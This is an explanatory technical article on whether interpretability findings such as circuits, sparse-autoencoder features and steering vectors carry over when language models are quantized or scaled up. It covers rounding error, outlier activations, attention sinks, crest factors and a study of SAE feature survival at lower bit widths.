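# Whether interpretability findings hold after quantization and across model sizes

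## What it means for a finding to carry over

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behavior. For language models, this requires access to the weights (the numbers learned in training) and many runs with the model's internals altered. Researchers therefore do much of it on small open models, or on larger ones compressed to fit on one graphics card. The models people rely on are usually larger, run at a different numerical precision, or both.

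Suppose a researcher studies a 4-bit copy of an open model and finds a direction in its internal activity that becomes active just before the model makes up a citation. A company runs the original 16-bit version and a related model ten times the size, and wants to use that direction to warn of made-up citations in both. Or suppose a developer studies a model at 16 bits, then serves a 4-bit version because it costs less. Both the company and the developer are treating a fact about one network as a fact about another. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey, lists this kind of transfer among the field's open challenges. Some mechanisms appear in many models, but many are specific to one model or task, and researchers cannot yet predict when an intervention will transfer.

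### How a transformer passes information

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token. This vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

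Two kinds of layer take turns writing to the stream. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one (its attention pattern), reads from the streams of the tokens with high weight, and writes the result into the current token's stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token's vector separately, using units called neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. All the values the model computes along the way are called activations, and unlike the model's weights, they change with the input.

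### Circuits, features and steering vectors

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that reproduces most of a model's performance on one task. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It is enough to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. In GPT-2 small, duplicate token heads mark the second "John" as a repeat. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence and steer attention away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

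The evidence for a circuit comes from interventions. Ablation removes a component's contribution to test whether the model depends on it. Wang and colleagues did this by replacing each component's output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. They found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a component's average output. With everything outside the circuit ablated by averaging, GPT-2 small kept 87% of its usual gap between the logits of the right and the wrong name. Activation patching is more targeted. It takes an activation from a run on one input and inserts it into a run on another, to see what that activation causes. When Wang and colleagues patched the direct paths from single heads to the output, using values from a sentence with other names, three heads in the later layers, the name movers, stood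 out because each produced a large drop in the gap.

Heads and neurons are parts that the designers put there. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that stands for a recognisable property of the input, and it need not line up with any single neuron. One common hypothesis is that models pack more features than they have dimensions into the same space, by using directions that are almost perpendicular. To pull them apart, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first. For an activation vector $x$ it computes

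$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, ReLU turns negative values into zero, and $d_i$ is the feature's direction. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and penalises total feature strength, so that few features are active at once. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average fewer than 300 were active on any token. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in images. When the researchers held it at ten times its maximum, the model started to describe itself as the bridge. The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves room for a good deal that no feature in the dictionary accounts for.

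A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations to push behavior one way. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added the difference, times a strength $c$, to the residual stream at one layer:

$$h' = h + c\,(h_{\text{love}} - h_{\text{hate}})$$

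The prompt "I hate you because" led to an insult without the steering vector and to a declaration of love with it. Other methods compute the vector by contrasting average activations over two groups of examples. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the effect of such a vector depends on the state it is added to and on the computation that follows. Whether a steering vector works therefore depends partly on the later layers, which matters for transfer.

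### What quantization does to the numbers

In quantization studies, full precision means 16-bit weights and activations, in the formats FP16 or BF16. Quantization stores or computes these numbers with fewer bits by rounding them to a coarse grid. The simplest quantizer is round-to-nearest (RTN). It divides each weight in a block by a step size $s$, rounds to a whole number and multiplies back. In the form that *LQ-LoRA* (2023) gives, leaving out a limit that keeps the whole numbers within range, a weight $w$ at $b$ bits becomes

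$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s), \qquad s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

Suppose a block of four weights, 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04, is quantized to 4 bits. The largest weight is 0.70 and the largest integer is $2^3 - 1 = 7$, so the step is $0.70 / 7 = 0.1$.

| Weight | Divided by step | Rounded | Multiplied back | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.3 | +0.03 |
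| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |

The smallest weight rounds to zero because it falls in the deadzone, the range below half a step. The largest value in the block sets the step size, so a single outlier makes the grid coarser for every other weight in the block.

Better quantizers change one part of this procedure. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error so far. AWQ (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) scales up the weights that multiply large activations before rounding, which reduces the relative error where it would affect the output most. QLoRA (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced NF4, which replaces the even grid with 16 levels at the quantiles of a normal distribution, which trained weights roughly follow. All three methods quantize only the weights and leave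 activations at 16 bits, a setting written as W4A16 when the weights have 4 bits. Activation quantization also rounds the values computed during a run, so W4A4 means 4 bits for both weights and activations.

The usual check on a quantized model is perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts running text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives each actual next token, so a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, Lin and colleagues measured 10.86 at FP16, 23.54 after 3-bit RTN and 11.39 after 3-bit AWQ. A result about "3-bit models" therefore means little unless the reader knows the quantizer. Even RTN varies a little. Lin and colleagues divide by $2^{b-1}$, which would make the step above 0.0875 and turn −0.33 into −0.35.

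### Four levels at which two models can match

If a second model also answers "Mary", the two models match in behavior, which is the weakest kind of match. Even that depends on how the answers are scored. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked "Mary" above "John" 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same task, presumably because it counts any other word as wrong.

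Saying that two models run the same algorithm, whichever parts carry it out, is a stronger claim than saying that they give the same answers. The difference between the claims matters on unusual inputs. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the answer by dropping the repeated name, then repeating both names should confuse it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from under 1%. Another model might identify the recipient differently, answer every ordinary prompt correctly and not have this weakness. Comparing only the models' answers to ordinary prompts would therefore give no grounds for expecting the failure in both.

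Two models can also contain the same type of component. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly influence the output, but some of them did not attend to either name. Components of the same type can also play different roles. Induction heads, for example, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, but in the GPT-2 small circuit their output serves as a signal that a name has occurred before.

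The most specific match is when the same component does the same job in both models, for example when head 9 in layer 9 is a name mover in each. This comparison only makes sense if the two models have the same components. It is also easy to overrate, because even a single model can keep its behavior and, as far as anyone can tell, its algorithm when the components involved change. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers in GPT-2 small at once, the gap between the names fell by only 5%, since backup heads took over the copying. One model may well contain several circuits for the same computation.

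### Trott's five axes

Defining a match does not justify expecting one in a model that researchers have not examined. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field lacks a principled basis for this expectation, and proposes five axes along which a mechanism in one model could correspond to a mechanism in another.

On the functional axis, components correspond if they do the same job, for instance if ablating them changes behavior in the same way. Trott treats this as the minimal standard. The positional axis is where they sit, by absolute layer or relative depth, and the developmental axis is when they form during training. On the relational axis, components correspond if they connect to other components in similar ways. An induction head, for example, depends on an earlier head that attends to the previous token.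 On the configurational axis, which is the most speculative, corresponding components may occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

An example from Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* shows why such distinctions help. A researcher reports that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M, a very small open model, link adjectives to their nouns. If the model were retrained from another random start, there would be no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this again, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The claim that some heads around the middle layers do this might generalize, and so might the claim that such heads form early in training, but the two claims need different evidence.

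Trott tested two of the axes, timing and location, on about the simplest mechanism available, heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. The study used nine random seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The timing was similar across seeds and sizes. At all four sizes the heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and their growth curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of one size and 0.95 between sizes. In larger models the curves rose somewhat earlier and peaked higher. The heads' location was much less consistent, even among 14M models that differed only in seed, some of which formed the heads in layer 3 and others in layer 4.

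This is encouraging for the approach, but it is an easy test. All 36 models share a family and a training set, and Trott identified the heads by their attention patterns alone, without ablating any, so the functional axis was not tested. The axes only specify which claim is being generalized. Justifying an extrapolation still requires checking that claim across enough models of the relevant kind. Induction heads have the best record so far, with support on every axis except the configurational one, which Trott believes nobody has examined.

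### Why precision and size are different gaps

A quantized model is the original with its numbers rounded. It has the same layers, heads and neurons in the same order, and a residual stream of the same width, so a researcher can compare the two models part by part. GPTQ relies on this pairing. For each layer with weights $W$ and inputs $X$, it looks for rounded weights $\hat{W}$ that minimise $\|WX - \hat{W}X\|^2$, the squared difference between the original layer's output and the rounded layer's. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) also uses the pairing. It applies one fixed SAE to a model and its rounded versions and checks which features survive. This is an example of reuse, which means applying a tool made on the original model to another model without changing the tool.

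A model and its quantized copy automatically match on several of Trott's axes. Their components have the same positions, training history and wiring, and plain rounding leaves each weight within about half a quantization step of its original value. Function and the strength of interactions between components may still differ. If a feature stops responding or a head stops copying, rounding is the only candidate cause. AWQ also rescales some activations between layers to compensate for its scaled-up weights, so raw values at those points can differ for reasons unrelated to damage.

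A larger model is trained separately. It has more heads and usually more layers, and none of its heads is the counterpart of head 9 in layer 9. A steering vector from GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, so it cannot be added to the residual stream of GPT-2 XL, which has 1,600. Equal width would not help much because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one can rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior. There is therefore no reason to expect the hundredth number in two models' streams to mean the same thing. The researcher normally has to refit, that is, find the circuit, train the SAE or compute the vector again on the new model, and then argue that the two results are versions of the same thing. If the argument fails, the cause could be size, the random start, different training data or a poor refit.

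For the company in the opening example, moving to the 16-bit model changes only precision, while moving to the larger sibling changes both precision and size. If the alarm fails on the sibling, the company can't tell from that failure alone whether precision or size was responsible. Testing the alarm on the small model at 16 bits would separate the two, and it takes little extra work because the company can reuse the same direction unchanged.

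## Outlier activations and rounding error

In the earlier rounding example, the weights ranged from 0.04 to 0.70, and rounding set only the smallest to zero. Activations vary much more. In most language models, a few values in an activation vector are tens or thousands of times larger than their neighbors. Since the largest value sets the step size, one such outlier can make nearly all the other values round to zero. Whether a finding survives activation quantization therefore depends a good deal on where a model's outliers are and how the quantizer handles them.

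### One large value among four

Suppose a model computes the activation vector (70, 3, −2, 0.4) and a quantizer rounds it to 4 bits. The outlier, 70, sets the step at 70 / 7 = 10, so values between −5 and 5 round to 0 and the result is (70, 0, 0, 0). A feature whose direction lies mostly along the last three coordinates would seem almost absent from this token, even if it was strong before rounding.

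Some quantizers, such as QuaRot (2024), avoid this by rotating the vector first. They multiply it by a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of plus and minus ones whose rows are perpendicular to each other, scaled so that lengths stay the same:

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}70\\3\\-2\\0.4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}35.7\\32.3\\37.3\\34.7\end{pmatrix}$$

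Each new value mixes all four old ones, which spreads the outlier almost evenly across them. The step drops to 37.3 / 7, or about 5.33, and the four values round to 7, 6, 7 and 7 steps. This matrix is its own inverse, so multiplying by it again rotates the rounded vector back.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 3 | −2 | 0.4 |
| Rounded directly | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
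| Rotated, rounded, rotated back | 71.9 | 2.7 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The last row is not very accurate. The fourth value is almost seven times too large, and the total squared error has only dropped from 13.2 to 9.4. But the second and third values have kept their signs and roughly their sizes, so rounding has not erased them. The benefit grows with vector length. An outlier of 70 spread over 4,096 coordinates adds only about 1.1 to each.

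Without the rounding step, rotating the activations and then rotating them back changes nothing. Some implementations fold the second rotation into the next layer's weights, so the activations stay in rotated coordinates. A steering vector or SAE from the original model needs the same rotation before it can work on these activations.

### Outlier dimensions and the role of training

Outliers became a practical problem when 8-bit quantization stopped working on larger models. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found that simple 8-bit rounding of weights and activations raised a 13B model's perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, which was worse than the 14.59 of a 6.7B model rounded the same way.

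*LLM.int8()* traces the failure to outlier dimensions, coordinates that hold large values at many tokens. A coordinate qualifies if its magnitude is at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of token positions. In a 6.7B model, one text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in six coordinates. Zeroing the outlier dimensions, of which there were at most seven, raised perplexity by 600–1000%, while zeroing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%. The method keeps the outlier dimensions at 16 bits and rounds the rest, which brought the 13B model's perplexity back to 12.45.

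In the best-known result on model size, the share of layers with outlier dimensions jumped from 65% to 100% between 6B and 6.7B parameters, and the share of token positions affected jumped from 35% to 75%. The two models also differed in developer and training data (the 6B model was EleutherAI's GPT-J and the 6.7B model came from Meta), so the jump may not be a size threshold that small models can't reveal. When Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues plotted the same models against perplexity, the rise was smooth. The number of outlier dimensions increased steadily as perplexity fell, but not steadily with size.

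In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) tested the alternative by training the same 6B architecture many times, changing one choice at a time. They rounded weights and activations to 8 bits and measured the relative drop in performance across eight tasks. The drop was 0.09% with strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights, here 0.1) and 1.36% with weak weight decay (0.001). Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update, made the drop smaller, and dropout made it larger. Training in FP16 led to a larger drop than training in BF16, which has a wider numerical range. Nearly all the variants performed about equally well before quantization, so ordinary benchmarks would not have distinguished them.

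A 52B model trained with the best of these choices lost only 0.26%, so large models don't have to quantize badly, although size still plays a part. Ahmadian and colleagues moved from 410M models to 6B ones because the small ones showed very little damage. A tool that seems robust to rounding on a 410M model may therefore not be robust at 6B. Longer training can have a similar effect. *S2D* (2026) compares three vision models with the same architecture and finds that outliers get worse with more pretraining, though the models also differ in other ways.

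### Massive activations and attention sinks

A second kind of outlier is rarer and much larger. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found values of up to about 2,600 in LLaMA2-7B, compared with a median magnitude of 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a hidden state were outliers of this kind, and they occurred in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break.

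Massive activations are different from outlier dimensions. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied the 2022 definition to LLaMA2-7B and 13B and found 10 and 25 outlier dimensions, none of which contained a massive activation. The distinction matters for rounding because many quantizers give each token its own step size. This limits the rounding error caused by a massive activation to the few tokens that have one, but it does not help with an outlier dimension, which is large at most tokens. With one step size for the whole hidden state, the 4-bit step in LLaMA2-7B would be about 375, and everything except the four massive activations would round to zero.

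Setting these four values to zero at the layer where they first appear raised perplexity to infinity and cut average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead changed almost nothing. They act as constants that later layers rely on, so this is also a strong example of why ablation by zeroing can mislead.

Massive activations are closely tied to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever their content. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations appear in layer 2, and from layer 3 onward most attention goes to the tokens that hold them. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) worked out how one leads to the other. The first token can only attend to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every prompt and push its vector toward one direction. An early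 MLP layer amplifies that direction roughly quadratically and writes huge values into a few coordinates. These values stay in the residual stream until a layer near the end cancels them.

Before each attention layer, the model normalizes the vector by dividing it by its length:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. For a token with massive activations, almost all of the length comes from those few values, so division shrinks everything else to nearly nothing. What is left is almost the same vector in every prompt. Attention heads can easily single it out, and many learn to put their spare attention there.

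In all seven Llama and Qwen models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues probed, more than 98% of the vocabulary produces massive activations when placed first in the input. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrowed the trigger further, to a single input coordinate of the responsible MLP layer. The position of this coordinate is fixed within each model.

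The location of massive activations varies with model size. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur in different coordinates from those in the 7B model and only at the first token. In LLaMA2-70B, they also occur at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". A researcher who finds massive activations in one model can expect to find them in a larger model of the same family, but has to locate them again.

A few individual weights can matter as much as these activations. Yu and colleagues (2024) called them super weights, because removing one can ruin a model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms the effect in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, but finds that removing the largest weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it does no harm. A weight's magnitude alone is a poor predictor of its importance, since Qwen's largest weights (1.20) exceed OLMo-1B's (0.83). Qwen and Gemma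 may still have super weights among their smaller weights, which the test did not remove.

### How common sinks are

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, counted sink heads in three open models from 2023 and 2024 with about a billion active parameters each. Two are dense, meaning every token uses all the weights. The third, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model. It replaces each MLP with 64 smaller ones and uses eight of them per token. A head counts as a sink head if it gives the first token at least 30 times the attention that an even spread would, and this pattern is the strongest of the six tested.

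| Model | Type and training data | Sink heads mid-training | Sink heads at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Dense, The Pile | 46.1% (80B tokens) | 57.8% (300B) |
| OLMo 1B | Dense, DCLM | 70.3% (264B tokens) | 80.9% (3,048B) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | Mixture of experts, DCLM | 50.8% (419B tokens) | 75.8% (5,117B) |

Two companion papers by the same author give different ranges for these models, 54–78% in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) and 43–78% in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026). The table uses the most detailed count. A GPT-2-style model with 124M parameters had only 20%.

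Xu attributes the gap between Pythia and OLMo to their training data. But OLMo also trained on ten times as many tokens and differs in some design details. At a similar point in training (300B tokens for Pythia, 264B for OLMo), the gap is 12 points, about half the final gap. OLMo and OLMoE are easier to compare because they share their data. In OLMo the share of sink heads jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighboring checkpoints, while in OLMoE it rose gradually and ended about five points lower.

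No model had a sink head in its first two layers at any checkpoint. Once a head became a sink, it stayed one. Heads that copy earlier text were much less stable. The task circuits of these models also differ considerably, as a later section describes.

If more than half the heads in two models attend mostly to the first token, the models' average attention patterns will look alike even when the remaining heads behave quite differently. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) notes that sinks distort attention-based analyses by concentrating attention on tokens without relevant content. It also proves that standard attention must form sinks for certain tasks. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it has to attend to some token even when none is relevant.

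### Designs that reduce sinks and outliers

If sinks exist because heads cannot switch off, giving heads a way to switch off should remove the sinks. Gated attention, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025, provides one by multiplying the attention output by values computed from the current token's vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this and several other changes by training 7B models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. Their sink ratio is a different measure from Xu's count of heads, so the two studies' percentages are not comparable.

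| 7B model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Gated attention, one gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Standard, no weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Standard, loss only on positions 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

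Gating nearly eliminates both sinks and massive activations without raising perplexity. A gate that ignores the current input fails, leaving the sink ratio at 42%. The other rows show that either sinks or massive activations can be reduced without the other. Extra normalization removes most of the large values but keeps the sinks, while training only on later positions removes most of the sinks but makes the largest activation ten times bigger. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also finds strong sinks without large outliers, and notes that gating needs an additional linear layer and more memory during pretraining. So a researcher cannot conclude from attention sinks alone that an unfamiliar model will be hard to quantize.

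Other work tries to reduce the outliers themselves. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) redesigned the transformer block and trained a 7B model with it, just above the size at which *LLM.int8()* had placed the jump in outliers. Kurtosis, a measure of how far a few values dominate, never rose above 10, and the model matched the standard design's training loss. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, a 2025 method by Park and colleagues that aims to make 4-bit quantization robust. Results about rounding damage in Llama-style models may therefore be a poor guide to models built in these newer ways.

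### The crest factor

Most existing models do have outliers, and it helps to have a number for how severe they are. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, use the crest factor, the largest absolute value in a vector divided by its root-mean-square (RMS):

$$C = \frac{\max_j |h_j|}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}$$

At 4 bits the deadzone extends to a fourteenth of the largest value, so rounding sets every value with magnitude below $C/14$ times the RMS to zero, where $C$ is the crest factor. With a crest factor of 47, the limit is 3.4 times the RMS, so very few values remain. With a crest factor of 3.7, the limit is 0.26 times the RMS, and about 21% of the values fall below it if they follow a normal distribution.

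Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured the inputs to every linear layer in five models, leaving out the attention sink. Without rotation, average crest factors ranged from 7.5 to 47.2. In every model, the input to the down-projection had the highest average. The down-projection is the last matrix of each MLP and returns the vector to the width of the residual stream.

| Model | Down-projection input, no rotation | After rotation |
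|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.2 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.1 | 7.0 (in blocks) |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 47.2 | 3.7 |

After a full Hadamard rotation, every input had a crest factor between 3.5 and 3.9, about what a normal distribution gives. The rotation also left far fewer values in the deadzone. Without it, 4-bit rounding set 93–98% of the down-projection input's values to zero, which removed 19–31% of the input's energy (the sum of the squared values). With it, rounding set 19–22% of the values to zero and removed only 0.5% of the energy.

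The crest factor also rises with size across the three Qwen3 models, from 28 to 39. This is weak evidence for a size effect, because larger models have wider down-projection inputs, and a wider vector can have a higher crest factor.

Qwen3-4B is the exception in the last column because its down-projection input has 9,728 coordinates, and QuaRot has no Hadamard matrix of that size. Cutting the vector into 19 blocks of 512 and rotating each one separately gets around this, but an outlier then spreads only within its own block. Rounding deletes 49% of the values and 4% of the energy, which is between the other two cases. Quantizing this one type of input raised the model's perplexity from 7.35 to about 10.2. A suitable matrix for the full width does exist, and using it lowered the crest factor to 3.85 and the perplexity to 7.8.

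Ten of the 42 popular open models that Sathyanarayanan and Xu surveyed have at least one width with this problem. The problem is not always serious. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, rotation in blocks brings the crest factor down to 4.1, and a full rotation made no measurable difference to the tasks they tried. Models described as "4-bit with rotation" can therefore have quite different amounts of damage, so a paper that uses one should specify how the rotation was done.

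The crest factor also indicates what kind of error to expect. When it is high, rounding mostly deletes signal, which harms copying and retrieval more than random noise of the same size does. When it is low, the error behaves more like noise. The crest factor is less useful for ranking models. Among the unrotated models, Llama-3.2-3B lost the most energy to the deadzone (31%) and Qwen3-1.7B the least (19%), but Qwen3-1.7B's benchmark scores fell furthest below what its perplexity suggested.

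None of this rounding happens in a W4A16 model. Interpretability results from weight-only copies are therefore poor evidence about models that also round activations.

### Models with no full-precision original

Every comparison so far has used a more precise model as the reference, but the choice of reference is itself a convention. Ahmadian and colleagues trained their models with 16-bit computations but stored the parameters in 32 bits, as is common, so a 16-bit release is already a rounded copy of the 32-bit parameters.

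Some developers release only lower-precision weights. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) largely in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, and published the weights in that format. OpenAI post-trained its open gpt-oss models (August 2025) with the expert layers' weights, which make up most of the total, in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Each group of 32 values in this format shares a scale, so an outlier increases rounding error only within its own group. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) stores its expert weights as 4-bit integers, and the company trained the model to work with them.

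Software such as DeepSeek's conversion script can convert such weights to BF16, but this only stores the same coarse values in a longer format. Nobody outside the company can therefore use the same SAE on the model before and after rounding. Rounding may not have damaged the model if training continued with the rounding in place, since the model had a chance to adapt. A researcher who fits a tool to the released weights is working on the weights that people run, so whether the tool transfers matters only when someone compresses the model further or applies the tool to another model.

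## Sparse-autoencoder features in quantized models

If a quantized model has a full-precision original, a researcher can apply the same SAE to both and compare them feature by feature. Evan Duan did this for two models in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* and found that features fade gradually as the number of bits falls. The evidence for the title's claim comes mostly from one of the two models, Gemma-2-2B, which seems to have been run without a token it needs.

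### One SAE for both versions

Duan used Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, a Google model about 30 times larger. For each model, Duan applied a public SAE to the residual stream, at layer 4 in Pythia and layer 12 in Gemma. Duan rounded the attention and MLP weights with RTN, using one step size per output channel (all the weights that feed one output value), and left the embeddings and activations at full precision. Duan then ran the original and rounded versions of each model on the same Wikipedia text, about 200,000 tokens for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma.

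Let $x_t$ be a feature's strength at token $t$ in the original model and $y_t$ its strength at the same token in the rounded one. The feature's score is the Pearson correlation between the two:

$$c = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, y)}{\sigma_x \, \sigma_y}$$

The covariance $\mathrm{cov}(x, y)$ is the product of the two strengths' deviations from their means, averaged over all tokens. $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the two strengths.

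A feature counts as survived if its score is above 0.9, degraded if it is from 0.5 to 0.9, and damaged if it is below 0.5. As a check, Duan compared the original model with itself, and every feature scored 1.

These cutoffs are easier to interpret with a simple model of the error. If rounding adds random noise to a feature, and the noise is independent of the feature's own value, the score is

$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma_e^2 / \sigma_x^2}}$$

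where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the noise. A score of 0.9 then means noise about half as large as the feature's normal variation, and a score of 0.5 means noise 1.7 times as large. So a feature that "survived" can still be fairly noisy.

The score also ignores scale. If a feature's activation halved at every token, the feature would still score 1, but a monitor that flags activations above a fixed threshold would start missing cases.

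Duan counted only features active on more than 0.1% of tokens, which leaves 5,688 of 32,768 in Pythia and 7,144 of 16,384 in Gemma. A feature for something as specific as a made-up citation could easily be rarer than that, in which case these results don't cover it.

### Gradual loss from 8 to 4 bits

The table gives the share of active features that survived and the share that were damaged. The remainder were degraded.

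| Bits | Pythia survived | Pythia damaged | Pythia perplexity | Gemma survived | Gemma damaged | Gemma perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 0% | +1.0% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 0% | +2.3% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | +14.7% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | +71.2% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | +371% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

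Quantizing to 8 bits leaves nearly all features intact. At 6 bits, many features become noisy but almost none lose their pattern, and serious damage starts at 5 bits. Rounding to 6 bits changed Gemma's weights by only about 5% on average, yet almost half the features fell below 0.9.

The percentage of features that survive depends a lot on the cutoff. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80% survive with a cutoff of 0.80, 73% with 0.85, 62% with 0.90 and 44% with 0.95. The choice of text matters much less. Three random samples of 100,000 tokens gave survival rates between 63% and 64%.

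Feature survival also depends heavily on the layer. Duan repeated the Pythia test at layer 2 and took the result as confirmation because survival again fell as the number of bits decreased. But at 6 bits, 99.95% of features survived at layer 2, compared with 62.4% at layer 4. Even at 5 bits, layer 2 kept 94.7%, more than layer 4 kept at 7 bits. Rounding errors from earlier layers add up in the residual stream, which probably explains part of the gap. However, the layers are only two apart, so the two SAEs may also differ in how sensitive they are to quantization. A survival rate from one layer is therefore weak evidence about the model as a whole.

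The 4-bit row is also a poor guide to the 4-bit models people use, because it comes from using one step size per channel, which is cruder than methods such as GPTQ and AWQ. On Pythia-1.4B, Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that quantizing weights to 4 bits raised perplexity from 19.7 to 20.1 with GPTQ and to 20.5 with AWQ. Those increases of 2% and 4% are closer to Duan's 7-bit results for the smaller Pythia than to the 4-bit ones. Duan warns against using perplexity to predict feature damage, so these increases don't establish that feature survival is also closer to the 7-bit figure.

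### The perplexity claim and a missing token

Duan's warning is based on Gemma, whose perplexity improved by 5.6% at 7 bits while 18.7% of its active features degraded. Measured a second way, perplexity also improved at 6 bits, by 3.5%, although only 51.3% of features survived. A developer who chose a quantizer by perplexity alone could prefer a model whose features had changed considerably.

Gemma's perplexity was far too high even before any rounding. Duan's main method, which cuts the text into separate blocks of 256 tokens, gave the original Gemma a perplexity of 458.5. The second method gave 46.4. It slides a window of 2,048 tokens over the text, so nearly every prediction has at least 1,536 tokens of context. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 8.73 for the same model, also on WikiText-2 with 2,048-token windows.

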